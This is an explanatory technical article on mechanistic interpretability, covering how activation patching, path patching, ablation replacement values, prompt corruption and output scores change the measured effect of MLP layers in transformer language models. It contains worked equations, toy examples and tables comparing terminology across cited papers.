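# Attention-context ablation and path patching of MLP layers

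## What patching an MLP layer measures

A transformer language model passes text through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, often want to know what one MLP layer contributes to an answer. They usually use activation patching, in which they overwrite the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let the model finish, and measure how much the answer changes.

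The measured effect of patching an MLP layer depends on how the experimenter treats attention. An attention layer consists of many heads that run in parallel. The experimenter can freeze the heads around the MLP layer, let them respond to the patch, disconnect them, or replace their outputs with those from the other prompt. "Attention-context ablation" is a descriptive label for comparisons of this kind, not a standard name. Depending on the version, papers use the terms path patching, attention freezing, attention knockout, severed graphs or context-aware ablation.

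Whether an MLP layer appears important can depend on which paths are patched. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. They replaced each component's contribution with the one from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and let the change reach the output only directly, not through other components. The last four MLP layers, 8 to 11 counting from 0, stood out, while MLPs 0 to 3 did not. Those early MLPs still mattered indirectly, because the attention heads that fetch the start year get their information mostly from them, at the position of the year itself. Corrupting the information those heads fetch from that position disrupted the circuit entirely.

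Unrestricted patching also points to the early layers. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), swapping MLP outputs at every position of a greater-than prompt had its largest effect at layer 1 of a conventional transformer. The effect was 0.95, where 1 means that the output has moved all the way to that of the other prompt. The two rankings come from different models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the architecture leads one to expect this kind of disagreement.

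### How attention and the MLP layer feed each other

Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a block. The residual stream is the running vector to which every attention head and MLP layer adds its output. The block computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{Attn}(h_1, \dots, h_i)$$
$$m_i = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i + a_i)\big)$$
$$h_i' = h_i + a_i + m_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention output, $m_i$ the MLP output, $\sigma$ a nonlinear function, and norm a rescaling step. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe GPT's blocks this way, and *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) still uses the same serial form.

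The term $a_i$ is part of the MLP layer's input. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, so at the end of the sentence about the war it can compare candidate years with 32 only if an attention head in the same block or an earlier one has brought the 32 there.

The block's output $m_i$ also affects attention in later layers, because every later head reads the stream to which $m_i$ was added. Each head computes queries, keys and values from the stream. The queries and keys determine its attention pattern (how much each position reads from each earlier one), and the values are what it reads. A change in $m_i$ can therefore alter both the attention patterns of later heads and the values they read. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) gives an example from a single algebra question, in which heads that favour racial identity tokens attended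 significantly less to the token naming a persona's identity after a patch to early MLP layers at that token.

Some models run attention and the MLP layer in parallel. In GPT-J, both take $h_i$ as input, so the MLP layer's input does not include $a_i$, and a change to attention in layer 15 first affects the MLP layer in layer 16. A paper's equations are not always a reliable guide to whether its model is parallel or sequential. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives equations in the parallel form, but it states elsewhere that MLP layers follow attention layers in its model, and it counts the same-layer MLP among the parts that an attention ablation can affect.

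### One patch, step by step

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched GPT-J on questions like "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" Take that as the clean prompt, one the model answers as studied, with 18. A corrupted prompt is a matched prompt changed so that the answer changes or is lost. "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" will do, with 32 as its answer. To test MLP layer 20 at the last token:

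1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of MLP layer 20 at the last token. This is the donor run.
2. Run the corrupted prompt untouched and record the logits (the raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities) of 18 and 32.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and overwrite the output of MLP layer 20 at the last token with the stored vector. This modified pass is the recipient run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
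4. Compare the logits of 18 and 32 with those from step 2.

If 18 becomes more likely relative to 32, the stored vector contained information that distinguishes the two questions, perhaps the sum or only the operands. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour, and any prompt activates many circuits. *How to Think About Activation Patching* (Nanda, 2023) recommends closely matched prompts because the circuits that recognise English, or that identify the next word as a name or a number, then do much the same in both runs, so the patch does not disturb them.

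Patching can detect a component's contribution only when its output differs between the two runs. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies how a model reassembles a word that is split into two tokens. When the donor and recipient words share their first token, the layer-1 attention output at the second token is almost the same in both runs, and patching it closes 1% of the gap between successful and failed reassembly. Patching the layer-1 MLP output closes 53%. Attention still carries information about the first token to the second, but swapping it has little effect because that information is almost the same in both runs.

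The four steps above describe denoising, which writes a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising writes a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two methods are not symmetric. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, while denoising only one does nothing. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, while noising only one does nothing.

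Their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" illustrates this for an MLP layer that depends on attention. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where one MLP neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the two word embeddings, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back even though the head in that run is still copying a random word, because the stored output already reflects what the head copied in the run it came from. Any MLP activation patched in from a donor run likewise carries the effects of that run's attention, however the experimenter treats the heads in the recipient run.

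### Two choices about attention

The attention context of an MLP layer is the attention patterns and attention outputs around it, before and after. An experimenter has to settle which run supplies them, and whether the heads after the patched layer may respond to the new value. (The heads before it cannot respond, since computation runs only forwards through the layers.)

With held attention, the experimenter fixes attention at its values from the recipient run, so later heads produce the same outputs as before the patch. With free attention, the default in ordinary activation patching, the recipient run supplies the context up to the patch and later heads recompute. With donor attention, the experimenter replaces attention with its values from the donor run. These settings can be combined, for instance by using donor attention before the patched layer and free attention after it.

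Let $F(m, A)$ be the score (for example, the logit of 18 minus the logit of 32) when the MLP layer outputs $m$ in attention context $A$. The subscripts $r$ and $d$ mark recipient and donor values, and $A_r^{*}$ is the context that results when the later heads recompute after the patch.

$$\text{isolated effect} = F(m_d, A_r) - F(m_r, A_r)$$
$$\text{contextual effect, free attention} = F(m_d, A_r^{*}) - F(m_r, A_r)$$
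$$\text{contextual effect, donor attention} = F(m_d, A_d) - F(m_r, A_d)$$

The last subtraction uses donor attention on both sides. Otherwise the result would include the effect of swapping attention itself, which may well be larger than anything the MLP layer does. In the baseline, the experimenter must also fix the MLP layer's output at $m_r$, because donor attention earlier in the network would otherwise change it. Subtracting the isolated effect from the donor-attention effect gives the interaction between the layer and its attention context, and subtracting it from the free-attention effect gives the part that depends on later heads responding.

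Attention is the only route from one position to another. If the experimenter fixes every later attention output, patching an MLP layer at any position before the last therefore has an isolated effect of exactly zero on the next token. This zero follows from the architecture, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the layer. It also explains much of the greater-than puzzle, because MLPs 0 to 3 act at the start year, and no direct path leads from there to the answer at the end of the sentence.

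Holding only the attention patterns is a weaker restriction. Later heads keep the same attention weights, but the values they read can change, so a patch at an earlier position still affects later ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) freezes the attention weights to separate the paths that run through the weights from those that run through the values. "Held attention" in a methods section can mean either restriction, and the two can give completely different numbers for patches at earlier positions.

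Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* how much a patch's effect can depend on later attention heads, though they patched attention heads rather than an MLP layer, and their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, takes images as well as text. They asked the model for the letter inside a named shape in a strip of panels. In 85.9% of cases, copying the outputs of 16 heads from a second run, at the token that names the shape, switched the answer to the letter in the panel that the second run had picked out. When they kept the patch but made 16 later heads read the original values, the original answer returned in 99.8% of cases. If an MLP layer's output affected the answer through later heads in this way, its free-attention effect would be large and its isolated effect close to zero.

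*Look Before You Leap* (2023) set every head's attention pattern to its value from a run with a different question (the donor run). This roughly preserved the heads' direct contributions to the output, but the MLP layers contributed about 26% less than in the donor run. Donor patterns alone do not reproduce the donor's MLP activity, so a description of "donor attention" also needs to state exactly what came from the donor.

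### Total, direct and indirect effects

The established names for these quantities clash, mainly because authors differ on what they treat as the cause. For McGrath and colleagues the cause is the component. Its total effect is the change in output when they replace its activation and let the rest of the model recompute, which is the contextual effect under free attention. Its direct effect is the change when they reset every other component to its original value, so that only the part that reaches the output without passing through any later layer remains. For an MLP layer at the last position this has a simple form:

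$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{m_d - m_r}{s}\, G\, W_U$$

Here $s$ is the scale of the final normalisation, kept at its original value, $G$ is a learned gain, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, applies the same projection to a layer's output without running a patch. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used it in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* to find the MLP layers that write wrong signs in multi-step mathematics. It takes little compute, but it leaves out everything a layer does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that this omission was severe in the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, where ablating a layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect. In the very late layers, which have little downstream of them, only the direct effect was sizeable.

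Meng and colleagues treat the prompt as the cause. They add noise to the subject of a factual sentence and define the total effect as the resulting drop in the right answer's probability, which averages 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring one internal state in the noised run then gives the *indirect* effect of that state, because the state mediates between prompt and answer. Stolfo and colleagues use "indirect effect" the same way. Overwriting one MLP output and letting everything later recompute can therefore be correctly described as measuring either the total effect of the MLP layer or the indirect effect of the prompt through it. The meaning of "direct effect" also depends on whether the prompt or the layer is treated as the cause. For Meng and colleagues, it is the part of the prompt's effect that flows through components other than the chosen one.

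Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, also call the free-attention result an indirect effect. They studied how GPT-2 small picks the correct one of two names, which it normally prefers by 3.56 logits. When they replaced the output of MLP 0 with its average over prompts containing other names, the model preferred the wrong name. Replacing the output of any other single MLP layer had little effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that MLP 0 matters so much because it acts as an extension of the token embedding. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after MLP 0 even lowers the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later components get information about token identity largely from MLP 0.

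To separate direct from indirect effects, researchers mostly use path patching, which lets a change travel only along chosen connections. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) motivates the method by noting that ordinary patching does not show whether a head influenced the logits directly or through a downstream component. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "direct effects" from those "diffused from intervened components". Researchers use "direct" in two senses. Wang and colleagues hold the other attention heads fixed but let later MLP layers recompute, so their direct effect includes paths through those layers. Hanna and colleagues treat each MLP layer as a separate component and exclude such paths. The first approach measures an isolated effect that is wider than the direct effect in the second sense. The two effects are the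 same if the experimenter also freezes the later MLP layers.

| Work | Operation | Name in the work | Equivalent in the terms above |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | replace one component, recompute the rest | total effect | contextual effect, free attention |
| Meng and colleagues; Stolfo and colleagues | replace one component, recompute the rest | indirect effect | contextual effect, free attention |
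| Wang and colleagues | knock out one MLP layer, recompute the rest | indirect effect | contextual effect, free attention |
| Meng and colleagues | corrupt the prompt, patch nothing | total effect | none: the whole difference between the two runs |
| Wang and colleagues | replace one component, hold other heads, recompute later MLP layers | direct effect | isolated effect |
| McGrath and colleagues | replace one component, hold everything else | direct effect | direct effect |

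## Choosing the prompts, the replacement values and the score

Before patching, an experimenter has to choose a pair of prompts, a value to replace the MLP output, and a way to score the result. Comparisons show that these choices can change which MLP layers appear to matter, regardless of what happens to attention.

### Corrupting the prompt

Symmetric token replacement swaps the words that carry the key information for similar words with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". Gaussian noising, Meng and colleagues' method, keeps the words but adds random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Noising doesn't require a second sentence, but a noised prompt has no natural answer to compare with the correct one.

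Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. The difference reversed on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, where token replacement gave the sharper concentration of MLP effects.

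Attention may be part of the explanation. Zhang and Nanda also used Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The heads that write the answer copy whichever name they attend to, and on clean prompts they give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the answer but leaves these heads working normally. Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct them recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement, but only about half of it under noise.

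Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it matters for any experiment that holds attention fixed, because a noised recipient run may supply an attention context that ordinary text would not produce, and freezing the heads keeps that damage in place. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still find the right answer. Like Zhang and Nanda, they prefer to replace tokens where suitable words exist.

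### Matching tokens and positions

If the donor prompt has one extra token near the start, a patch at any later position inserts a vector computed for the wrong word. Similarly, an attention pattern for twelve tokens does not fit a prompt of thirteen. The two prompts therefore need to be the same length, and they should also differ at few positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that loss is typically much higher when two prompts differ at many positions, even if most of those tokens are irrelevant to the task. The greater-than prompts avoid this, since "1889" and "1801" differ in only one token.

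The token that changes determines what the patch can find. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected only one of the three main answer-writing heads. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every technique found all three. The pair of sums from the previous section, 11 plus 7 and 25 plus 7, has the same limitation. It can reveal layers that respond to the first operand or to the result, but not layers that recognise addition, because both prompts ask for a sum. (Pairs that change the operands and keep the result help to separate the first two.)

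Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results also cancels some biases, such as GPT-2 small's preference for "John" over "Mary" regardless of context. Nanda reports in *Attribution Patching* that this preference accounts for about 1 logit of a total difference of about 3.

Patching every position at once shows whether a layer matters anywhere in the prompt, and patching positions one at a time shows where. When Li and Janson set a component to zero, they do so at every position except the padding token at the start, because that token's activations are the same for every prompt and heads often attend to it when no other token stands out.

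Experimenters can also patch several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, but the joint effect can exceed the sum of the single-layer effects. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, respectively. One possible reason is that a joint patch keeps corrupted information from passing between the layers in the window. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

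### Choosing the replacement value

Let $m(x)$ be the MLP layer's output on prompt $x$, and $D$ the set of prompts for the task.

| Method | Value that replaces $m(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the layer adds nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[m(X)]$ | How much does the answer depend on the layer departing from its average output? |
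| Resample ablation | $m(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $D$ | What happens if the layer responds to some other prompt of the same kind? |
| Counterfactual ablation | $m(\tilde{x})$, with $\tilde{x}$ matched to $x$ | How much does the layer contribute to the difference between two chosen prompts? |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$, the constant that does least damage | How well could the model do without any information about the prompt from this layer? |

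Counterfactual ablation, which many papers also call resample ablation, is the noising version of activation patching. Another variant, context-aware mean ablation, averages over the contexts in which a given token can appear.

Zero ablation removes everything a layer writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so zero is not a neutral value. Mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is constant across the task. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

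*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the choice of replacement value can change which connections count as part of a circuit. Its example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but it doesn't count under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Earlier work had scored three circuit-finding algorithms, all built on resampling, against the zero-ablation circuit and found them imperfect. After Miller and colleagues adjusted two of them to rank connections instead of whole components, all three matched the resampling circuit perfectly.

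Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt. *Spoofing* inserts information that is false or that conflicts with what the other components carry. Suppose a classifier decides between two labels using a single component. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label probability 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$. If the component's value is replaced with its value on an input with the other label, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

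Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by training the replacement:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X;\, m \leftarrow a),\; M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M(X; m \leftarrow a)$ is its output with the MLP layer set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the two. No replacement that carries no information about the input can give a lower average distance than the best constant. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average distance is the average of its constants' distances, which can't be lower than the best constant's.

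Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. However, the experimenter has to train the constant, and the best constant depends on what else is ablated.

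Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zero, mean and resample ablation on a single scale. They studied individual units, mostly MLP neurons, in four models that judged statements true or false. If a neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its opposite, setting it to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{(a + a') - 2v}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the opposite prompt's value. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of $4 / (-2) = -2$. This pushes the neuron well past its value on the false statement instead of erasing the true–false signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 over a balanced dataset, but Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value on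 single pairs. Resampling from matched prompts gives a dose of 1 or −1 with roughly equal probability.

### How much the choice changes results

Some findings hold when the method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples add an extra 1 to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra 1 made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the prompt. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting inputs to a protein language model and found that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

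Finer measurements are less stable. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when everything outside it takes its mean value. Miller and colleagues found that resampling and ablating at all token positions instead of selected ones each lowered this figure. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it, with a median well over 100% at selected positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping all outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, could make the circuit's accuracy look up to 85 percentage points higher. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), circuit scores for two Llama models varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

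A better-designed experiment can reduce this sensitivity to the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave a detection score (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros and 0.753 when they were means. A ranking that accounts for the ablation of other heads scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement value tested.

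### Scoring the output

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It ignores anything that raises both equally, such as a layer that makes every number more likely. Researchers often rescale it into a normalised recovery:

$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit of 18 minus the logit of 32 is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt, and 1 after the patch. Then $R = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$, so the patch has closed half of the gap.

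The same patch has a different recovery when measured by probability. If 18 and 32 are the only plausible answers, the probability of 18 is 0.98, 0.12 and 0.73 in the three runs, so the recovery is 0.71. Probability can also barely change when the logit difference changes substantially. A patch that moves the logit difference from −6 to −3 raises the probability by 4.5 percentage points, while one that moves it from −1.5 to 1.5 raises it by 63.5 points, although both add 3 logits.

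The same distortion can hide components that work against the right answer, such as two heads in IOI. Token replacement had already lowered the right name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda found both heads when they scored patches by logit difference, but only one when they used probability. The choice of score also changed where MLP layers seemed to matter in factual recall. Their effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

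The logit difference can improve even when a patch only damages the model, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe. The damage pushes the output towards uniform, which lowers the logit of the wrong answer favoured by the corrupted prompt relative to that of the correct answer. In the example above, a uniform output has a logit difference of 0 and scores a recovery of 0.33, although the patch supplied no information about the sum. Checking the two answers separately exposes the problem.

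KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{KL}(P_{clean} \,\|\, P_{patched}) = \sum_t P_{clean}(t) \log \frac{P_{clean}(t)}{P_{patched}(t)}$$

It registers any departure from normal behaviour, in either direction, including changes that have nothing to do with the task.

Normalised scores can fall below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit that scored 3.48, because its logit difference was more than three times that of the full model. Small denominators also make averages unreliable. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the averages gives 98%, while averaging the two percentages gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score changed substantially depending on whether they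 averaged or divided first.

### Keeping the isolated and contextual runs comparable

The gap between an isolated and a contextual effect is meant to show what attention contributes, but any other setting that differs between the two measurements also contributes to the gap. If the prompts differ, the measurements may concern different information, and the size of the swap would also change, which would change the interaction. The patched positions have to match too. If an experimenter patches only the last token with attention held fixed but every token with attention free, the second result also includes the MLP layer's effect at earlier tokens.

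The replacement vector must also be the same in every attention context. An optimal constant retrained for each context adapts to that context and may hide the interaction. Even a mean can vary between contexts, because changing attention in earlier layers changes the MLP outputs being averaged.

The choice of score alone can create or hide a difference. Suppose an MLP patch adds 3 logits under both held and donor attention, but the starting logit difference is −6 in one case and −1.5 in the other. There is no interaction in logits, but the probability increases from the example above (4.5 and 63.5 points) suggest a large one.

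Normalisation can instead hide an effect of the attention context. Suppose the clean logit difference is again 4. The patch moves the score from −2 to 1 under held attention, and from 1 to 2.5 under donor attention. Dividing each change by the distance from its own starting score to the clean score gives a recovery of 0.5 in both cases, so the context seems irrelevant. Dividing both changes by the original gap of 6 (from −2 to 4) gives 0.5 and 0.25, which correctly shows that the patch did half as much under donor attention.

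## Isolating an MLP layer by holding attention fixed

Path patching is the usual way to measure an MLP layer's isolated effect. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace connections between attention heads and also applied it to MLP layers in an appendix.

### The path patching algorithm

The sender is the component whose output the experimenter replaces, here an MLP layer. The receiver is the point at which the change may arrive. It is either the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later attention head. The full procedure takes four forward passes:

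1. Run the donor prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run the recipient prompt and store the output of every attention head, along with the score.
3. Run the recipient prompt again with the sender's donor output written in and every head's output fixed at its stored value. MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute. Record what the receiver computes from the altered stream, for example a head's new query.
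4. Run the recipient prompt once more with the sender back at its own value, and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes. Compare the score with the one from pass 2.

Passes 3 and 4 can't be merged. Pass 3 freezes every head's output, including the receiver's, so the receiver's new query doesn't affect later layers yet. Pass 4 recomputes the receiver's output using that query. The sender is back at its recipient value, so the change passes only through the query. Heads after the receiver are also recomputed, and the score includes their changes, so the procedure holds attention fixed only between the sender and the receiver.

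The shortest path from an MLP layer goes directly to the logits. To patch it, the experimenter needs only the first two passes, and can then add the difference $m_d - m_r$ to the stored final state and apply the last normalisation and the output matrix.

The second route also runs through later MLP layers, with attention outputs held. Let $\delta^{(k)}$ be the change in the residual stream as it enters block $k$, at the position of the patch. It starts as $\delta^{(\ell+1)} = m_d - m_r$ after a patch to layer $\ell$, and each later MLP layer adds its own response:

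$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \delta^{(k)} + \mathrm{MLP}_k\big(h^{(k)} + a^{(k)} + \delta^{(k)}\big) - \mathrm{MLP}_k\big(h^{(k)} + a^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(k)}$ and $a^{(k)}$ are the recipient run's stream and attention output, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ includes the normalisation at its input. Pass 3 computes this sum. No fourth pass is needed because the receiver is the end of the stream.

The third route leads into a later head and needs all four passes. A head computes its query at the position where it writes, and its keys and values at the positions it reads. An MLP layer at an earlier token can therefore reach a head at the last token only through that head's keys and values, while an MLP layer at the last token reaches it mainly through the query. Wang and colleagues used this kind of reasoning when they chose to patch the queries of the heads that write the name in their task. Those heads appeared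 simply to copy the tokens they attend to, and the keys at an early name were unlikely to contain much about the task.

| Route from the MLP layer | What responds | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the logits | final normalisation | 2 |
| Through later MLP layers to the logits | later MLP layers and normalisation | 3 |
| Into a later head's query, key or value | MLP layers before that head, then everything after it | 4 |

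The first two passes serve every sender, so each further measurement adds zero, one or two passes, depending on the route. The third route still takes many passes because there are so many receivers. GPT-2 small has 792 pairs of an MLP layer and a later head. Each pair needs a pass for each of the head's three inputs, and each of the 11 MLP layers with later heads needs its own third pass. Including the two shared passes, a full sweep takes 2,389 passes for a single pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

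Discarding unpromising heads first can make path patching faster. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, removed 56% of the candidates on average with a pruning method that takes little compute, and path patching on the remainder ran 59.63% to 93.27% faster than on the full model. They patched only attention heads, though, so it's unclear how well this works when the senders are MLP layers.

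### Choices that change the result

The algorithm above freezes attention outputs. Freezing only the patterns, which leaves the route through values open, needs three passes: two to store the donor value and the recipient patterns, and one to run the patch. (Masking attention edges is a different operation, since it takes away what a head would have read.)

The experimenter must also decide whether later MLP layers recompute. Wang and colleagues let them recompute, which suits a circuit made of heads because an MLP layer between two heads is part of the connection. This choice is less natural when the sender is an MLP layer, because its measured effect then includes the contributions of all later MLP layers.

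A toy model shows how much these choices can change the results. The residual stream is a single number, equal to 1 in the recipient run, and the score is its final value. The patch raises the sender's output from 0 to 2. A head that attends to its own position with a fixed weight then writes $-(x-1)/2$, and an MLP layer after it writes $\max(0, x-2)$, where $x$ is the value of the stream each one reads. In the recipient run, both write 0.

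| What may respond to the patch | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| The later MLP layer, with attention outputs held | 3 |
| The head and the later MLP layer, with only attention patterns held | 1 |

If the head's output is frozen, the later MLP layer receives 3 and adds 1. If only the attention pattern is frozen, the head subtracts 1, as a head might in self-repair, so the MLP layer receives 2 and adds nothing.

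Normalisation is easier to overlook. Before applying the output matrix, the model divides the residual stream by its scale, so a patch can change the logits just by increasing that scale. Suppose the logit of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one by 4, and a patch adds a vector that favours neither answer but doubles the scale. The difference falls to 2 if the model recomputes the scale and stays at 4 if the scale is frozen. Wang and colleagues recomputed it, which is closer to what the model does. McGrath and colleagues kept the original scale, which makes the direct effects of different layers additive.

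### Whole paths instead of single connections

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, generalised the method so that no type of component is frozen by rule. They write the model as a graph and let the experimenter name the paths from input to output that matter. Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, it computes

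$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. Giving every occurrence its own copy yields

$$G_T(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = f_1\big(f_0(x_1) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_3) + x_4$$

If $f_0$ is the MLP layer under study, putting the donor input into $x_3$ alone changes only the direct path from $f_0$ to the output. Putting it into $x_1$ alone changes only the path from $f_0$ through $f_1$. Putting it into both is ordinary activation patching of $f_0$. Wang and colleagues also choose paths this way, sending the donor input along every path from the sender to the receiver that avoids the heads in between.

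Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually run the test the other way round. They keep the recipient input on the paths that a hypothesis calls important, put the donor input on all the others, and check that the output stays the same. The score is the proportion explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with the unimportant paths swapped}}{\text{average change with all paths swapped}}$$

One of their tests, on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers, shows how much intermediate processing at the same token can matter. Induction heads attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. The hypothesis that these heads take their values straight from the token embedding explained 64.1% of their effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads at the same token raised this to 86.2%. For the queries, the same change raised the figure from 48.7% to 72.6%.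 An experimenter who had frozen those first-layer heads would have underestimated how much information the induction heads get from a single token.

This scheme treats each normalisation step as part of the layer it feeds, and applies it to whatever mixture of donor and recipient contributions arrives there. All unimportant paths receive the same donor input. Otherwise, three layers that compute the same thing would contribute values from three different prompts, and the average of those values might be unlike anything the model normally produces.

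A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. If several identical components decide an answer by majority vote, any group that contains a majority explains everything, and the rest look unimportant. A hypothesis can therefore omit an MLP layer that the model uses.

The number of paths through a model doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers in total, so it has nearly 17 million paths, even if each attention layer counts as one unit and only one token position is considered. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) nevertheless score individual paths with their method, *IPE* ("isolating path effects"). Their premise is that most edge-based methods don't isolate a single path. If an experimenter patches the connection from MLP 0 to MLP 1 and then runs the rest of the model, MLP 1's altered output affects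 every later component, and the score combines the effects of all those routes.

IPE passes on only the change that belongs to the chosen path. For a path from layer $a$ through layer $b$ to the logits, let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the layers' inputs in the recipient run and $x_a'$ the input to $a$ in the donor run. Then

$$\Delta m_a = f_a(x_a') - f_a(x_a)$$
$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

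and only $\Delta m_b$ enters the final residual stream. The direct contribution $\Delta m_a$ stays out of it. The result is the same as changing a single copy of the input in the scheme of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A second version removes the path instead of swapping it, by starting from $\Delta m_a = -f_a(x_a)$.

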